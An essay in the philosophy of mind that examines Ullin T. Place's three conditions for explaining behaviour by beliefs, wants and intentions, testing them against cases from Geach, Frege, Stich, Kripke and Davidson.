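# When beliefs, wants and intentions explain behaviour: three conditions and the cases that test them

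## The three conditions and where they come from

People ordinarily explain what someone does by what that person believes, wants or intends. For example, a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Philosophers call this a mentalistic explanation or, for a grammatical reason, an intensional one. People explain the behaviour of dogs, babies and chess programs this way almost as readily as that of their neighbours, and philosophers disagree about whether they should. In *Skinner's Verbal Behavior I*, the British philosopher and psychologist Ullin T. Place (1981) argued that anyone who explains behaviour this way makes three assumptions about the agent, all related to language.

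To explain why the woman is carrying an umbrella, the neighbour needs to know both that she believes it will rain and that she wants to stay dry. Someone who enjoys getting soaked could also believe it will rain and still leave the umbrella at home. And if the woman expected fine weather, wanting to stay dry would give her no reason to carry it.

Peter Geach, a logician and later Place's colleague at Leeds, made the half of this point that concerns belief in his 1957 book *Mental Acts*. He was arguing against the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that believing something meant being disposed to behave in a range of ways. Ryle's example was a gardener who expects rain, and so leaves the watering can in the shed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings. Geach replied that these are signs of expecting rain only in a gardener who wants the garden to do well; a disgruntled servant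 who hoped to see it ruined would act differently on the same expectation. Samuel Johnson once did penance in the market place at Uttoxeter, and he may have begun by standing bareheaded until the threatened shower fell. Nobody could recognise that as expecting rain without knowing that he wished to do penance. Place added the converse about wants, but made an exception for wanting to do a particular thing, because knowing that someone has such a want already gives us some idea of what she will do.

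Some philosophers have taken Geach's point to refute the idea that beliefs and wants are dispositions. In a later chapter on Ryle's behaviourism, Place answered with an analogy to Ohm's law. You need both the voltage and the resistance to work out the current in a wire, but that is no reason to doubt that the wire has a resistance.

### Attitudes and dispositions

Believing, wanting and intending are propositional attitudes, states whose content we express with a clause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives two examples: Galileo believes that the earth moves, and Pia hopes that it will rain. These attitudes fall into two broad families, those like belief and those like desire. A belief is true if the world is already as the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants.

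A disposition is a lasting property that shows in what a thing would do in given circumstances. Glass is brittle even when nothing strikes it, because it would shatter if something hard did. Place held that beliefs are dispositions too. On his account, a person believes something if she does, would or could assert it, or agree to it, when someone asks her the right questions and she has no motive to deceive.

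Ryle had denied that a disposition could be a cause, on the ground that only events are causes. Place disagreed. On his view, to say that one thing caused another is to say that the second would not have happened without the first. A pane's brittleness can therefore be a cause, since the stone would not have broken the pane if it had been less brittle. Place also defended dispositional explanations against the charge that they are empty. Molière's doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", which doesn't explain why opium in general has that effect. But if the question is why one particular man dozed off after supper, "he had taken opium, and opium puts people to sleep" is a good answer. "Because she believed it would rain" is an answer of this second kind. It explains one act by a standing fact about the woman and leaves open what in her brain accounts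 for that fact.

### Directedness and opacity

Place carefully distinguished two features of mind and language whose names sound identical. The first is directedness, which philosophers call intentionality, with a *t*. The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano held in 1874 that every mental state is directed towards an object, which may not exist. Place found something like this in the behaviour of most free-moving animals, which seek goals and avoid threats that do not yet exist and may never exist.

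The other feature, opacity, belongs to sentences. Normally, whatever is true of a thing under one description is true of it under any other. Skinner wrote *Verbal Behavior*, and Chomsky reviewed *Verbal Behavior*, so Skinner wrote a book that Chomsky reviewed. But Jones may know that Skinner wrote *Verbal Behavior* without knowing that Skinner wrote a book that Chomsky reviewed, because he may never have heard of the review. Place's other example concerns a want. Jones wants to smoke pot, and smoking pot is a criminal offence, but this doesn't mean that Jones wants to commit a criminal offence. A position in a sentence is an opaque context if replacing one description with another of the same thing can make a true sentence false. This logical feature is called intensionality, with an *s*. The philosopher William Kneale recommended the two spellings in 1968.

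Jones may go to great lengths to find his pot, and his persistence shows directedness. The inference fails because of how English sentences about Jones work. In Place's view, behaviourists who objected to mentalism accepted directedness and fully intended to explain it, but objected to the opaque language in which people ordinarily describe it.

Place explains the swap's failure with the quotation account, on which the clause after "believes" or "wants" gives the gist of what the person has said or would say. Jones would say that he wants to smoke pot but not that he wants to break the law, so the second report misquotes him. This account is open to dispute, and much of Place's later argument depends on it.

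Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, later took the separation further. He argued that directedness is a mark of all dispositions. A brittle pane is directed towards a breaking that has not happened, in the same thin sense that a man who wants an apple is directed towards eating one. Unlike a falling stone, living things detect and correct departures from the route to the outcome. But Place did not find opacity in every disposition. All his attempts to build an opaque context out of "the pane of glass is liable to break" failed.

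### Why a defence of Skinner raised the question

Place (1924–2000) had worked in both philosophy and psychology. According to the *Biography of Ullin T. Place*, he studied both subjects at Oxford, where Ryle was a formative influence, and then taught psychology in Adelaide from 1951 to 1954. His 1956 paper "Is Consciousness a Brain Process?" became a founding text of the theory that mental processes are brain processes. He worked as a clinical psychologist in the British National Health Service from 1960 to 1966. Colleagues in the United States won him over to B. F. Skinner's behaviour analysis when he visited in 1965. He moved to the philosophy department at Leeds in 1970.

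Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) treats speech as behaviour that its past consequences have strengthened or weakened, like any other habit. The linguist Noam Chomsky reviewed the book in 1959, and most readers thought the review was devastating. Place guessed that for every person who had read the book, at least a dozen had read only the review. Place conceded that Chomsky had found at least one major flaw, but he wanted to defend the project of describing speech without opaque language.

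The philosophers Paul Grice, John Searle and Jonathan Bennett offered the obvious rival to Skinner's account of utterances. They seemed at first to be his allies because, like him, they regarded an utterance as a piece of behaviour and asked first what it does for the speaker. But they answered by citing the speaker's intentions, which they explained by what the speaker believes and is trying to achieve, while Skinner cited what had followed similar utterances in the past. To choose between the two accounts, Place needed to know what people assume when they explain anything by an intention.

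Place rejected the reasons behaviourists usually gave for avoiding such explanations. Some argued from evolution that people and earthworms must be described in the same vocabulary. Place replied that humans may differ in kind from other animals, perhaps because they talk. Others said that science cannot appeal to purposes. He answered that a man's real reasons are causes of his act, since he would not have acted without them. Others complained that beliefs can be observed only by introspection, and he replied that Ryle and the psychologist Edward Tolman had already shown how to define them through public behaviour. He concluded that there is no serious case against explaining human conduct by beliefs and wants. His own, narrower objection was that such explanations assume an agent who can already talk, so using them to explain talking in general is circular.

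### The conditions as Place stated them

Place called the three conditions assumptions, and said that we make all of them whenever we explain a living organism's behaviour in terms of beliefs, wants and intentions.

1. The individual is "a reasonably intelligent adult human being" with the verbal skills to make assertions about his situation or assent to them, act on those assertions, answer questions, make requests, announce his intentions, and follow the rules and instructions he receives.
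2. The individual actually would say what the explanation implies that he would say. If the explanation is that he is following a rule, then someone has actually given him the relevant instruction, or he has given it to himself.
3. What he is disposed to say, or the instruction, makes a causal difference. Had he not been disposed to say it, or had nobody given him the instruction, he would not have acted, or been disposed to act, as he does.

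The woman with the umbrella easily meets the three conditions. She can talk, and if someone stopped her at the door, she would say that it looks like rain and that she does not want to get wet. If she had not been disposed to say so, she would have left the umbrella in the hall.

Taken literally, the first condition excludes a bright ten-year-old and any machine, however well it converses. But Place gave no argument for the words "adult" and "human". All his later objections to attributing beliefs to animals and infants depend on whether they can speak and understand speech, and he treated a child partway through learning to talk as a borderline case. So it seems fair to read the condition as requiring verbal competence, and "adult human being" as describing who had that competence in 1981.

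The woman can meet the second condition without having said anything, as long as she would. Place set a stricter requirement for rule-following, that the person has actually received an instruction. A rule in his primary sense is a standing command, such as "Always shut the door when you come into the room". Someone who shuts doors out of habit, without ever having received the command, is not following it. Rule-following in this sense is close to what Skinner called rule-governed behaviour, which is controlled by a verbal statement of what leads to what.

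The third condition rules out explanations that fit the agent's words but get the cause wrong. The woman might take the umbrella every day because it hangs on the strap of her bag. She would sincerely say that rain is coming, but she would have carried the umbrella regardless. The condition is harder to apply when the words and the act have a common cause. If the dark sky made her ready to say "rain" and, by a separate route, made her reach for the umbrella, the words and the act would come and go together without the act depending on the words. Place supplied the conditional but no method for telling such a case from one in which the act does depend on the words.

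He saw no objection, "scientific or otherwise", to talk of beliefs and intentions when all the assumptions hold. If any one of them fails, he said, such talk becomes "problematic, to say the least", which is much weaker than calling it false.

### Two objections where the first condition fails

Place used stronger language when discussing animals, very young children, and people with intellectual disabilities so severe that they neither speak nor understand more than rudimentary speech. He spoke of "grave objections" and gave two.

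The first objection is that the attribution relies on a fiction. If "the dog believes that its master is home" gives the gist of what the dog would say, it presupposes a dog that could say it, and there is no such dog. The second objection is that we can't check what we attribute to a dog or a newborn in the two ways we can with an adult. When we credit an adult with a belief, we can compare our guess with what she has said and with what she has understood of what other people have said to her.

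One of these objections concerns truth and the other concerns evidence, so they need different replies. A philosopher who rejects the quotation account can dismiss the fictitious speaker, since other accounts of belief reports don't treat them as quoting the dog. That philosopher still needs a way to find out which belief the dog has. A good non-verbal test may supply evidence to replace the missing checks, but it doesn't show that a report that quotes could be true of a creature without speech. Place called the loss of the checks "perhaps" the more important of the two objections, but he did not show that no other check could do the same job.

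Even in 1981 he allowed another explanation of opacity for verbs of perceiving, searching, wanting a thing, and feeling. On this explanation, the description specifies which things would end the search or satisfy the desire. A hungry cat can want food in this sense even though there is nothing it would say. But he saw no such alternative for "know", "believe", "decide" and "intend". He added that when a want and a belief together explain a decision, as the wish to stay dry and the expectation of rain do, the want must also count as a quotation.

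### What Place withdrew in 1999 and what he kept

In the last full year of his life Place added notes to the 1981 paper, and he began the first by calling much of the paper outdated. He gave up the hope of a science of behaviour free of intensional language, if that means language about possible as well as actual events. The psychologist Jay Moore had pointed out to him that Skinner's own central terms are intensional in this sense. A "stimulus class" includes stimuli that the animal has never met and may never meet, provided they would have the same effect. Place kept the claim that opaque contexts are quotations of what someone has said or may be presumed to have said. He also kept the charge of circularity and left the three conditions unchanged.

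In another note, Place returned to the case of Jones and considered whether "Jones wants to commit a criminal offence" is wrong because it misdescribes the goal of his behaviour, rather than because it misquotes him. He tested this with the example of a dog that wants its master to throw a stick that is four feet long. We can naturally say that the dog wants its master to throw a four-foot stick, although the dog knows nothing about measuring in feet. Place concluded that swapping descriptions causes an error only where there is somebody to misquote.

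This supports the quotation account for people, but it is hard to reconcile with his first objection. If a report about a dog does not behave like a quotation, the person making it is not pretending that the dog can speak. Place nearly admitted this in 1996, when he wrote that a clause about what pleases a dog merely picks out the circumstance that evokes its response. On that reading, the ordinary dog owner's report involves no fiction, and the remaining objections are that evidence is scarce and that "believes" may not mean the same thing of a dog as of its owner.

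Place made a further change in a separate paper, *Vagueness as a mark of dispositional intentionality* (1999). He discussed the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who works a pump to replenish a house's water supply and poisons the supply in doing so. The man's intention to replenish the supply does not entail an intention to poison it. In 1981 Place would have explained this by quotation. He now explained it by agents' failure to foresee everything their acts bring about, which, in the sense he meant, does not require words. He rejected an explanation based on what the agent would say because animals also do things they do not intend, in exactly the same sense.

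Place's son Thomas reads the final position differently. His *Understanding the Types of Language in Behavioural Science* (2022) cites an unpublished paper of April 1999 to show that his father still regarded opacity as the mark of a quotation. He lists intentions with beliefs and desires among the states that only skilled language users can have, but allows that animals can have emotional states such as fear and anger. This list matches the 1981 paper but is hard to reconcile with the published 1999 paper, on which an animal without language can intend one thing and bring about another. That leaves belief as the state for which the elder Place's demand for speech has the most support.

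## Whether a belief report quotes what the believer would say

Place derived the three conditions from the quotation account, on which the clause "that it will rain" in "she believes that it will rain" gives the gist of what the woman would say. If that account is right, the report can be true only of someone who talks and who would say that it will rain. Otherwise, the report might be true of a creature that has never said anything, and Place would need another reason to require speech.

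### The argument from reported speech

Place began with a grammatical parallel, which he credited Geach with noticing. Psychological verbs take the same constructions that English speakers use to report speech. Speakers report a statement with "that" (she said that it was raining), a question with "whether" or "what" (he asked whether it was raining), and an order with "to" (they told him to come in). Similarly, people believe that it is raining, wonder whether it is raining, and decide to come in.

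Place then argued that swapping two names for the same person can make a true report of either kind false. He adapted an example from the American logician W. V. Quine about a Roman orator, known in English as both Tully and Cicero, who denounced the conspirator Catiline. If Philip uttered the words "Tully denounced Catiline", it doesn't follow that he uttered the words "Cicero denounced Catiline". If he said that Tully denounced Catiline, it doesn't follow that he said that Cicero did. He may also believe that Tully denounced Catiline without believing that Cicero did.

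With "uttered", the reason is that Philip never used the name "Cicero". With "said", the reporter promises the sense of Philip's words but not the exact words. Place concluded that "believes" works like "said", except that the reporter gives the sense of what Philip would say if the question came up. This conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how good the other explanations are.

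Sometimes a belief report stays true when one term is swapped for another. Martha Kneale, a historian of logic, wrote to Place in 1993 with two examples. In one, someone knows that the Greeks have always been great seafarers. The Greeks are the Hellenes, and Place saw nothing obviously wrong with concluding that this person knows that the Hellenes have always been great seafarers. In the other, George knows that daffodils have parallel-veined leaves. Plants with such leaves are monocotyledons, but George may well not know that daffodils are monocotyledons. Place proposed that a swap is acceptable in indirect speech if everyone in the linguistic community knows that the two terms cover the same things. People treat reports of speech this way, letting a reporter use her own words if they won't mislead. But Place's proposal makes the truth of a report about George depend partly on what other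 people know.

### Three uses of "must"

Place thought that the most convincing evidence for his account came from outside psychology, in the different uses of "must".

"Must" can express logical necessity, as in Pythagoras's theorem that the square on the hypotenuse must equal the sum of the squares on the two shorter sides. If someone has drawn the hypotenuse in blue, we can't replace "the hypotenuse" with "the blue line" and conclude that the square on the blue line necessarily equals the sum of the other two, because the blue line might have been one of the shorter sides. "Must" can also express causal necessity. If you remove an arch's keystone, the arch must collapse, and if Joe Bloggs designed the arch, then something he designed must collapse. "Must" can also state a rule. If you must not smoke in this building, and Bloggs designed it, then you must not smoke in something he designed.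 Place held that replacing one description with another works for the arch and the building.

Place explained the difference by what each sentence is about. The theorem can be restated as "It is necessarily true that the square on the hypotenuse equals the sum of the other two", which comments on a proposition. But the smoking ban can't be restated as "It is necessarily true that you will not smoke in this building", because people do smoke where they must not. The ban is about a building and what people may do there. In Place's view, opacity appears only when we are talking about what someone says or might say.

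The smoking example is more ambiguous than he supposed. "You must not smoke in something that Joe Bloggs designed" could mean that smoking is banned in every building Bloggs designed, which does not follow from a notice in one of them. The inference works only if "something that Joe Bloggs designed" is our own way of identifying the building.

A bigger problem is that a context can be opaque even when there is nobody to misquote. A geometry teacher who calls the theorem necessarily true is commenting on a proposition, not reporting what anyone believes or would say. In 1999 Place wrote that swaps fail only where misquotation is possible, but his own theorem example seems to be a counterexample, unless "quotation" covers propositions that no particular person would assert. The "must" test links opacity to talk about propositions, but it does not show that a belief report quotes the believer.

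### Descriptions that mark a range

Place had made an exception for seeing, searching, wanting an object and feeling an emotion. If a man is looking for "a pen", the description specifies that any pen would end his search, whereas "his pen" specifies that only one would. For an emotion, the description can identify what would arouse or calm it. The quotation account is available here too, since the man could say what he was looking for, but we don't have to adopt it. Place made no such exception for reports of what someone is thinking about, because there our only evidence is what the thinker says.

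He also said that both explanations fall under a more general principle, that a description inside an opaque context indicates the range of cases in which some behaviour, verbal or not, is liable to occur. The clause after "believes" could perhaps do this without quoting anyone. "She believes that it will rain" might mark the range of situations in which her behaviour would get her what she wants. Taking an umbrella and bringing in the washing both make sense if rain is coming.

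In 1981 Place argued from grammar that a belief report quotes what the believer would say. "Look for" takes a noun phrase, but "believe" takes a whole sentence in the form of reported speech. However, "pleased" can take such a sentence too, as in "Joe is pleased that Victor has returned", and Place later held that if Joe is a dog, the clause merely identifies what is pleasing him. So by Place's own account, a clause in the form of reported speech doesn't always report speech, and he needed something besides grammar to show that it does after "believes".

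### Thoughts, inner sentences and possibilities

The German logician Gottlob Frege explained these failures of substitution in 1892. "Morning Star" and "Evening Star" both refer to Venus but present it in different ways. Frege called the way a term presents its object the term's sense. He held that words in reported speech stand for their usual senses, not their usual objects.

Place counted Frege as an ally and quoted him at length. But in one of the quoted passages, Frege says that an indirect quotation designates a thought. By "thought" he meant an abstract object that many people can grasp and that would exist even if nobody did, not something a speaker says or a brain contains. On this view, when Philip believes that Tully denounced Catiline, he stands in a relation to one such thought, and replacing "Tully" with "Cicero" gives a different thought. This explains why the replacement can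 make a true belief report false, without assuming that Philip would say anything. Frege did believe that human beings need sentences to grasp thoughts, but he saw no contradiction in supposing that other beings might not.

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor held that believing something is having a representation in the brain, structured like a sentence, that plays the right part in causing thought and action. This inner code isn't English or any other spoken language, and Fodor argued that infants must already have it to learn to speak.

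Stephen Stich (1983), in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, made the case for this kind of theory, though he did not hold it himself. He asked the reader to imagine a tiny screen in the head that displays a person's beliefs in English. When an elephant comes into view, "there is an elephant in front of me" appears on the screen, and when the elephant leaves, the sentence disappears. Stich said that even a perfect record wouldn't be enough to make the sentences her beliefs. If surgeons could remove the screen without changing what she thought or did, the sentences would be only a by-product of her beliefs. But if a device scanned "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian" and added "Sven loves pasta", and added nothing when someone covered the line about Sven, the sentences would be doing what beliefs do. This requirement is much like Place's third condition, except that it applies to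 an inner sentence rather than a disposition to speak.

Mental-sentence theorists can use Place's grammatical evidence as well as he can. Stich cited the philosopher Zeno Vendler, who had found striking parallels between the clauses that follow "believes that" and those that follow "said that". Place thinks the likeness suggests that belief reports quote what the believer would say, but to a mental-sentence theorist it suggests that speakers and believers are both related to sentences, which the speaker utters and the believer stores.

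These theorists can also explain why beliefs combine according to their form. If a woman believes that all Italians love pasta and learns that everyone at Sven's party is Italian, she will probably conclude that everyone there loves pasta. Place could say that she would assert all three things if asked, but that wouldn't explain why she becomes ready to assert the third. He would have left that question to the study of the brain.

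The two theories can both be true, because they answer different questions. Stich stressed that mental-sentence theorists are offering a hypothesis about what beliefs are, not an analysis of the ordinary concept, while Place was explaining what people mean when they report beliefs. But if the hypothesis is right, a creature without speech could be in the same kind of state as a human believer. Place could still say that the usual wording was wrong for that creature, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it has no beliefs.

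Another American philosopher, Robert Stalnaker, defined belief without mentioning words or sentences. He identified what someone believes with the set of all the ways the world might be if the belief were true. Roughly, a creature believes that it will rain if it is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy its desires in a world where it was going to rain.

Stalnaker's approach works well for descriptions. In one of Stich's examples, David believes that Bart is a spy, and Bart is the president of Yale, but David may not believe that the president of Yale is a spy. The two clauses pick out different sets of possibilities, because in some possibilities Bart is a spy and somebody else runs Yale. Names are harder for the approach to handle. Tully and Cicero are the same man, so there is no possibility in which Tully denounced Catiline and Cicero did not. The two clauses therefore pick out the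 same set, and swapping one name for the other in a belief report should not change whether the report is true.

Stalnaker replied that a person who accepts a sentence about Cicero but rejects the same sentence with "Tully" in its place is unsure what the names stand for. Similarly, he held that every theorem is true in every possibility, so someone who doubts a theorem must not fully know what some sentence expresses. His account was designed to describe beliefs without referring to words, but it has to refer to them when the beliefs involve names or theorems. This suggests that a creature without speech might expect rain, but could hardly believe something about Tully without believing it about Cicero.

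### Pierre's two cities

Saul Kripke's 1979 paper "A Puzzle about Belief" tests whether we can infer what people believe from what they assent to. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He has heard about a splendid city called Londres and says sincerely, "Londres est jolie." Later he moves to a shabby part of London, where he learns English from his neighbours without translating anything. He looks around and says, "London is not pretty." He never realises that London is Londres, and he stands by what he said in French.

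Kripke used two principles that most people accept without thinking. One is that if a normal speaker sincerely assents to a sentence on reflection, he believes what the sentence expresses. The other is that a correct translation of a true sentence is true. Together they imply that Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that London is not pretty. But Pierre may be an excellent logician, and logic alone would not show him his mistake, because he is missing a fact about geography.

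Place's second condition, that a believer would say what we attribute to him, makes the puzzle worse. Pierre would say that London is pretty if asked in French, but would deny it if asked in English. So whether he meets the condition depends on the language of the question.

We can report Pierre's speech accurately and consistently by saying that he says in French that London is pretty and in English that it isn't. It is harder to explain what he does. Suppose Pierre saves up to leave his ugly surroundings, and in the same week writes to a cousin in Lyon urging her to honeymoon in Londres. We explain the saving by his belief that London is not pretty and the letter by his belief that London is pretty. Both reports give the gist of something he would say, but we can't tell from either which belief he will act on in a given situation. For that we need to know which name he has in mind, and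 a report of the gist in English leaves this out. Place's rule about common knowledge doesn't help, because everyone who speaks both languages, except Pierre, knows that the two names refer to the same city.

Exact words may not be enough either. In Kripke's companion example, Peter has heard separately of a pianist and a Polish statesman, both called Paderewski, and doesn't realise they are the same man. He assents to "Paderewski had musical talent" when thinking of the pianist and rejects it when thinking of the statesman. Place could reply that Peter would tell us which Paderewski he meant if we asked. That is fair, but it makes the belief depend on much more than whether Peter would assent to one sentence.

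Kripke thought that cases like Philip's might show more about the strain in our ordinary practice of reporting beliefs than about the meanings of names. That is a reason for caution in basing any theory of belief, whether Frege's or Place's, on the Tully and Cicero example. But Pierre and Peter speak fluently, so their cases don't support the view that belief needs no language. They show only that assent is a rough guide to belief even in people who can talk.

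### Whose words make the report opaque

The words in a belief report are the reporter's. The American philosopher Donald Davidson's analysis of reported speech, described in Michel Seymour's *Indirect Discourse and Quotation*, makes this clear. It splits "Galileo said that the earth moves" into two sentences, "Galileo said that" and "The earth moves". The word "that" refers to the reporter's own next utterance, and the report is true if Galileo once said the same thing. Replacing "the earth" with another description of the same thing doesn't affect whether the second sentence is true, but it changes what "that" refers to, so "Galileo said that" may become false.

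Galileo must have said something for this report to be true, but he never said it in English. If we extend the analysis to belief, something about the believer must match the reporter's words. It could be a disposition to speak or act, or a state of the brain. *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, a contribution to the Brains Blog, takes a view of this kind. It models the causes of behaviour with the logical relations among the sentences we use to report attitudes. The believer need not contain those sentences, just as a storm does not contain the equations that forecasters use to model it. The words also belong to the reporter on Daniel Dennett's view that we attribute beliefs in order to predict behaviour.

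Place's best evidence that the believer's speech matters is that opacity seems to depend on who the believer is. Suppose Victor is the Bishop of Sodor and Man. If Joe is a man, he can be pleased that Victor has returned without being pleased that the bishop has. Place, following Davidson, held that if Joe is a dog or a baby, we may swap the descriptions freely, as with the dog and the four-foot stick. Only Joe differs between these cases, since the reporter and the sentence are the same.

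Anyone who thinks that only the reporter's words matter has to explain this contrast. One possible explanation is that the man might or might not know that Victor is a bishop, so careless use of the word "bishop" will mislead people about him. Nobody supposes that the dog has a view on the matter, so nobody is misled. The contrast would then depend on what Joe can know, and it would support Place only if knowing such things requires speech. Knowing that someone is a bishop very likely does require speech, but opacity gives us no reason to think that knowing where a stick is does.

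### Reed and Thomas Place on the final view

Two writers have disagreed about whether Place still held the quotation account when he died. Phil Reed (2022), in *The concept of intensionality in the work of Ullin T. Place*, traced a series of positions in which Place took opacity to be the mark first of the mental, then of the intentional, then of the dispositional, and finally of the "conversational". By "conversational", Reed meant that opaque sentences give a vague gist, as everyday talk and gossip do.

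Thomas Place replied that his father took opacity to be the mark of a quotation, and that none of the papers Reed cited uses the word "conversation". He thought Reed had misunderstood the 1999 paper on vagueness. That paper is about the way a disposition leaves open how it will show itself, not about loose talk. For example, someone may intend to put a book on a table but not in any particular spot. He also accused Reed of confusing intensionality with the intension of a term, which is roughly its meaning.

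Thomas is clearly right on the main point. Place's paper on vagueness calls opacity "the mark of a quotation" near its end. So does an email of 19 October 1999 that Thomas posted as *Conceptual Analysis and the Behaviourist Repudiation of Mentalism* and that Reed quotes. Reed is more convincing when he says that opaque language need not be about the mind, since the theorem about the hypotenuse is not.

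But Place had narrowed the account more than Thomas's reply suggests. In 1981 he said that the quotation account was the only plausible one for "want to". In drafts from autumn 1999, which Thomas edited as *Introduction to Essays in Radical Empiricism*, Place called it a mistake to treat desires as propositional attitudes. Wanting something, he wrote, is mainly a disposition to stop striving once one has it, and a dog can do that. Thomas finished editing these drafts in January 2023. His reply to Reed, which his blog says he wrote that April, still lists desires among the states that only language users can have.

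In the October email, Place also conceded that "expect" need not imply that the subject can use language, although in 1981 he had grouped it with "believe". So by the end of his life he would have accepted that a creature without speech can want to stay dry and expect rain, but he still refused to say that it believes that rain is coming.

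## An adult who acts on a decision she can state

Place thought the clearest case was that of an adult who acts on an explicit decision and can give a reliable account of it when asked. Suppose Ruth hears on Sunday evening that the railway has cancelled Monday's 7.20 train. She wants to be at a nine o'clock meeting, so she decides to catch the 6.52, which she has never taken before. She tells her husband, sets the alarm, and gets on the 6.52 on Monday morning.

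Ruth has the verbal skills that the first condition requires. She has made an assertion about the trains and acted on it, and she could have answered her husband's questions or asked him to feed the cat. She has also announced an intention, which Place compared to making a promise. If Ruth says "I want to catch the 6.52", she is partly warning her husband what she will do and partly asking him not to get in her way, whereas if she says "I'm going to catch the 6.52", she is telling him how far he can count on her to catch it.

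The second condition is that, when she acts, she would say what we attribute to her. She did say it on Sunday, but if she had read at midnight that the 7.20 was running after all, that remark would not be good evidence of what she believed on Monday. It is better to ask her on the platform, where she would say that the 7.20 isn't running and that she has a meeting at nine. If we say instead that she was following an instruction she gave herself, a note on the kettle reading "Leave by 6.30" would be enough evidence.

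The third condition is that she would not have gone if she had not been disposed to say these things. That is easy to believe of Ruth, who takes the 7.20 on all other working days. But we can't infer it from her words or the fact that she caught the train.

### The reason because of which she acted

Suppose Ruth's friend Helen always takes the 6.52, and Ruth enjoys her company. Ruth then has two reasons to be on that train, and she would sincerely agree that she has both. But she may have taken it only to get to the meeting, and not thought of Helen until she saw her on the platform.

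Someone can have a reason for doing something and yet do it for a different reason. The best-known argument that reasons are causes starts from this difference between having a reason and acting on it. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson 2001), Davidson held that the word "because" marks the difference, and that the only promising account of this "because" is that the reason caused the act.

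A primary reason, as he called it, consists of a favourable attitude towards actions that have a certain property and a belief that this action, under some description, has that property. Ruth wants to do whatever will get her to the meeting on time, and believes that catching the 6.52 will. He included "under some description" because of cases like this one. A man flips a switch to turn on the light, and without knowing it alerts a prowler. These are two descriptions of one action, but his wanting to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch and not why he alerted the prowler. So swapping descriptions of an action can make a correct explanation wrong, just as swapping descriptions inside a belief report can make a true report false.

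Davidson argued against followers of the later Wittgenstein, such as A. I. Melden, who held that we explain an act by fitting it into a pattern. For example, we understand why a driver near a turning raises his arm once we learn that he is signalling. Davidson agreed that giving a reason redescribes the act. But a driver could know that he should signal, know how to, and raise his arm at the right moment to wave to a friend. Signalling would then fit the circumstances without being the reason he raised his arm.

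Some of his opponents objected that causes require laws, and that no law connects wanting to be at a meeting with catching a train. He answered that anyone who watches a rock go through a window knows the rock broke it, though hardly anyone could state a law that predicts which blows break which windows. He thought some law must cover the case, but it may be a law of physics that doesn't mention rocks or windows. Similarly, we can know that Ruth got out of bed because she wanted to be at the meeting without knowing any law about people and meetings.

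*Reasons, actions, and the will* credits this paper with overturning a consensus that reasons could not be causes, and adds that many philosophers now find the opposite view obvious. That view still has critics. According to *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength*, a philosopher explaining why Ruth acted on one reason rather than the other has to say that it moved her more strongly, and those who deny that reasons are causes can say that too. The dispute is then about what this strength is. But it is hard to see how one reason could move Ruth more strongly than another and make no difference to what she did.

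Place also held that reasons are causes, but the example of Helen is a problem for his test for a cause. If Ruth would have caught the 6.52 for Helen's company anyway, she would have got up even without the meeting, yet the meeting may still be what got her up. Davidson's later essay "Freedom to Act" discusses a man who chooses to do something that outside forces would have made him do anyway. Davidson said that the man's doing it intentionally still depended on his choice. This doesn't save Place's test, because Ruth would have caught the train intentionally for either reason. The third condition is therefore too strict when a second reason would have led to the same action.

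### The climber who lets go

The condition can also be too lenient. In an example Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted the victim dead, and that desire led to the death, but few people would say without hesitation that he killed the victim intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. David Armstrong suggested that events must run roughly as the agent had reasoned they would, from trigger to bullet to wound. Davidson was unsure whether this requirement would solve the pig case, but he thought that a related problem, in which the chain goes wrong inside the agent, could not be solved.

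Donald Davidson's example was a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. He doesn't choose to let go, and he doesn't do it intentionally.

The climber seems to pass all of Place's tests. He can talk, and if he were honest, he would say that he wanted to be rid of the weight and that letting go would achieve that. If he had not been in a state to say so, he would not have been unnerved and would have held on. But saying that he let go because he wanted to be rid of the weight would wrongly describe a slip as something like murder.

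Place could reply that the explanation also credits the climber with an intention, and that the climber would never have announced "I'm going to let go". That is a good answer to Davidson's version of the case. But suppose the climber does decide to let go on the count of ten, and is so horrified by his decision that he loses his grip at three. He would have announced that intention, so the reply doesn't cover this case. Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the agent's reasons for it, and the three conditions don't spell it out either.

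Ruth's case seems to avoid this problem because her conduct stayed under the control of her decision. If the railway had moved the 6.52 to another platform, she would have gone to that platform. An unnerved hand doesn't correct itself in this way. An observer could look for this difference, though it isn't a definition and someone could probably invent a counterexample.

### Three ways for words and act to match

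Leaving aside second reasons and slips, at least three causal arrangements would make Ruth's words fit what she does.

In the speech-first arrangement, the news made Ruth ready to say that the 7.20 was cancelled, and this readiness got her out of bed. She may have said the words to herself when the alarm went off. In the common-cause arrangement, as with the dark sky and the umbrella, the news left some trace in her brain, and that trace separately prompted the words and got her out of bed. In the act-first arrangement, a passing lorry woke her, she found herself at the station early, and she became ready to say that she had come because of the cancellation only after she was there.

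We can often exclude the act-first arrangement by asking people beforehand. Ruth told her husband on Sunday, so her readiness to say it did not come from what she did on Monday. (People do sometimes find their reasons afterwards, and get them wrong.)

To tell the other two arrangements apart, we would have to change Ruth's readiness to speak without changing the trace. Asking her beforehand isn't enough, even over a longer record. Suppose that on 20 of 100 working mornings she is ready to say that the 7.20 is cancelled, and that she catches the 6.52 on those 20 and no others. We would expect this if her readiness to speak gets her up, and also if the trace causes both her readiness and her early start. Removing the trace wouldn't help, because in either arrangement she would neither say the 7.20 was cancelled nor catch the 6.52. But suppose we could take away her readiness to speak on ten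 of the 20 mornings and leave the trace as it was. She would stay in bed on those ten in the speech-first arrangement, but still catch the 6.52 on all 20 in the common-cause arrangement.

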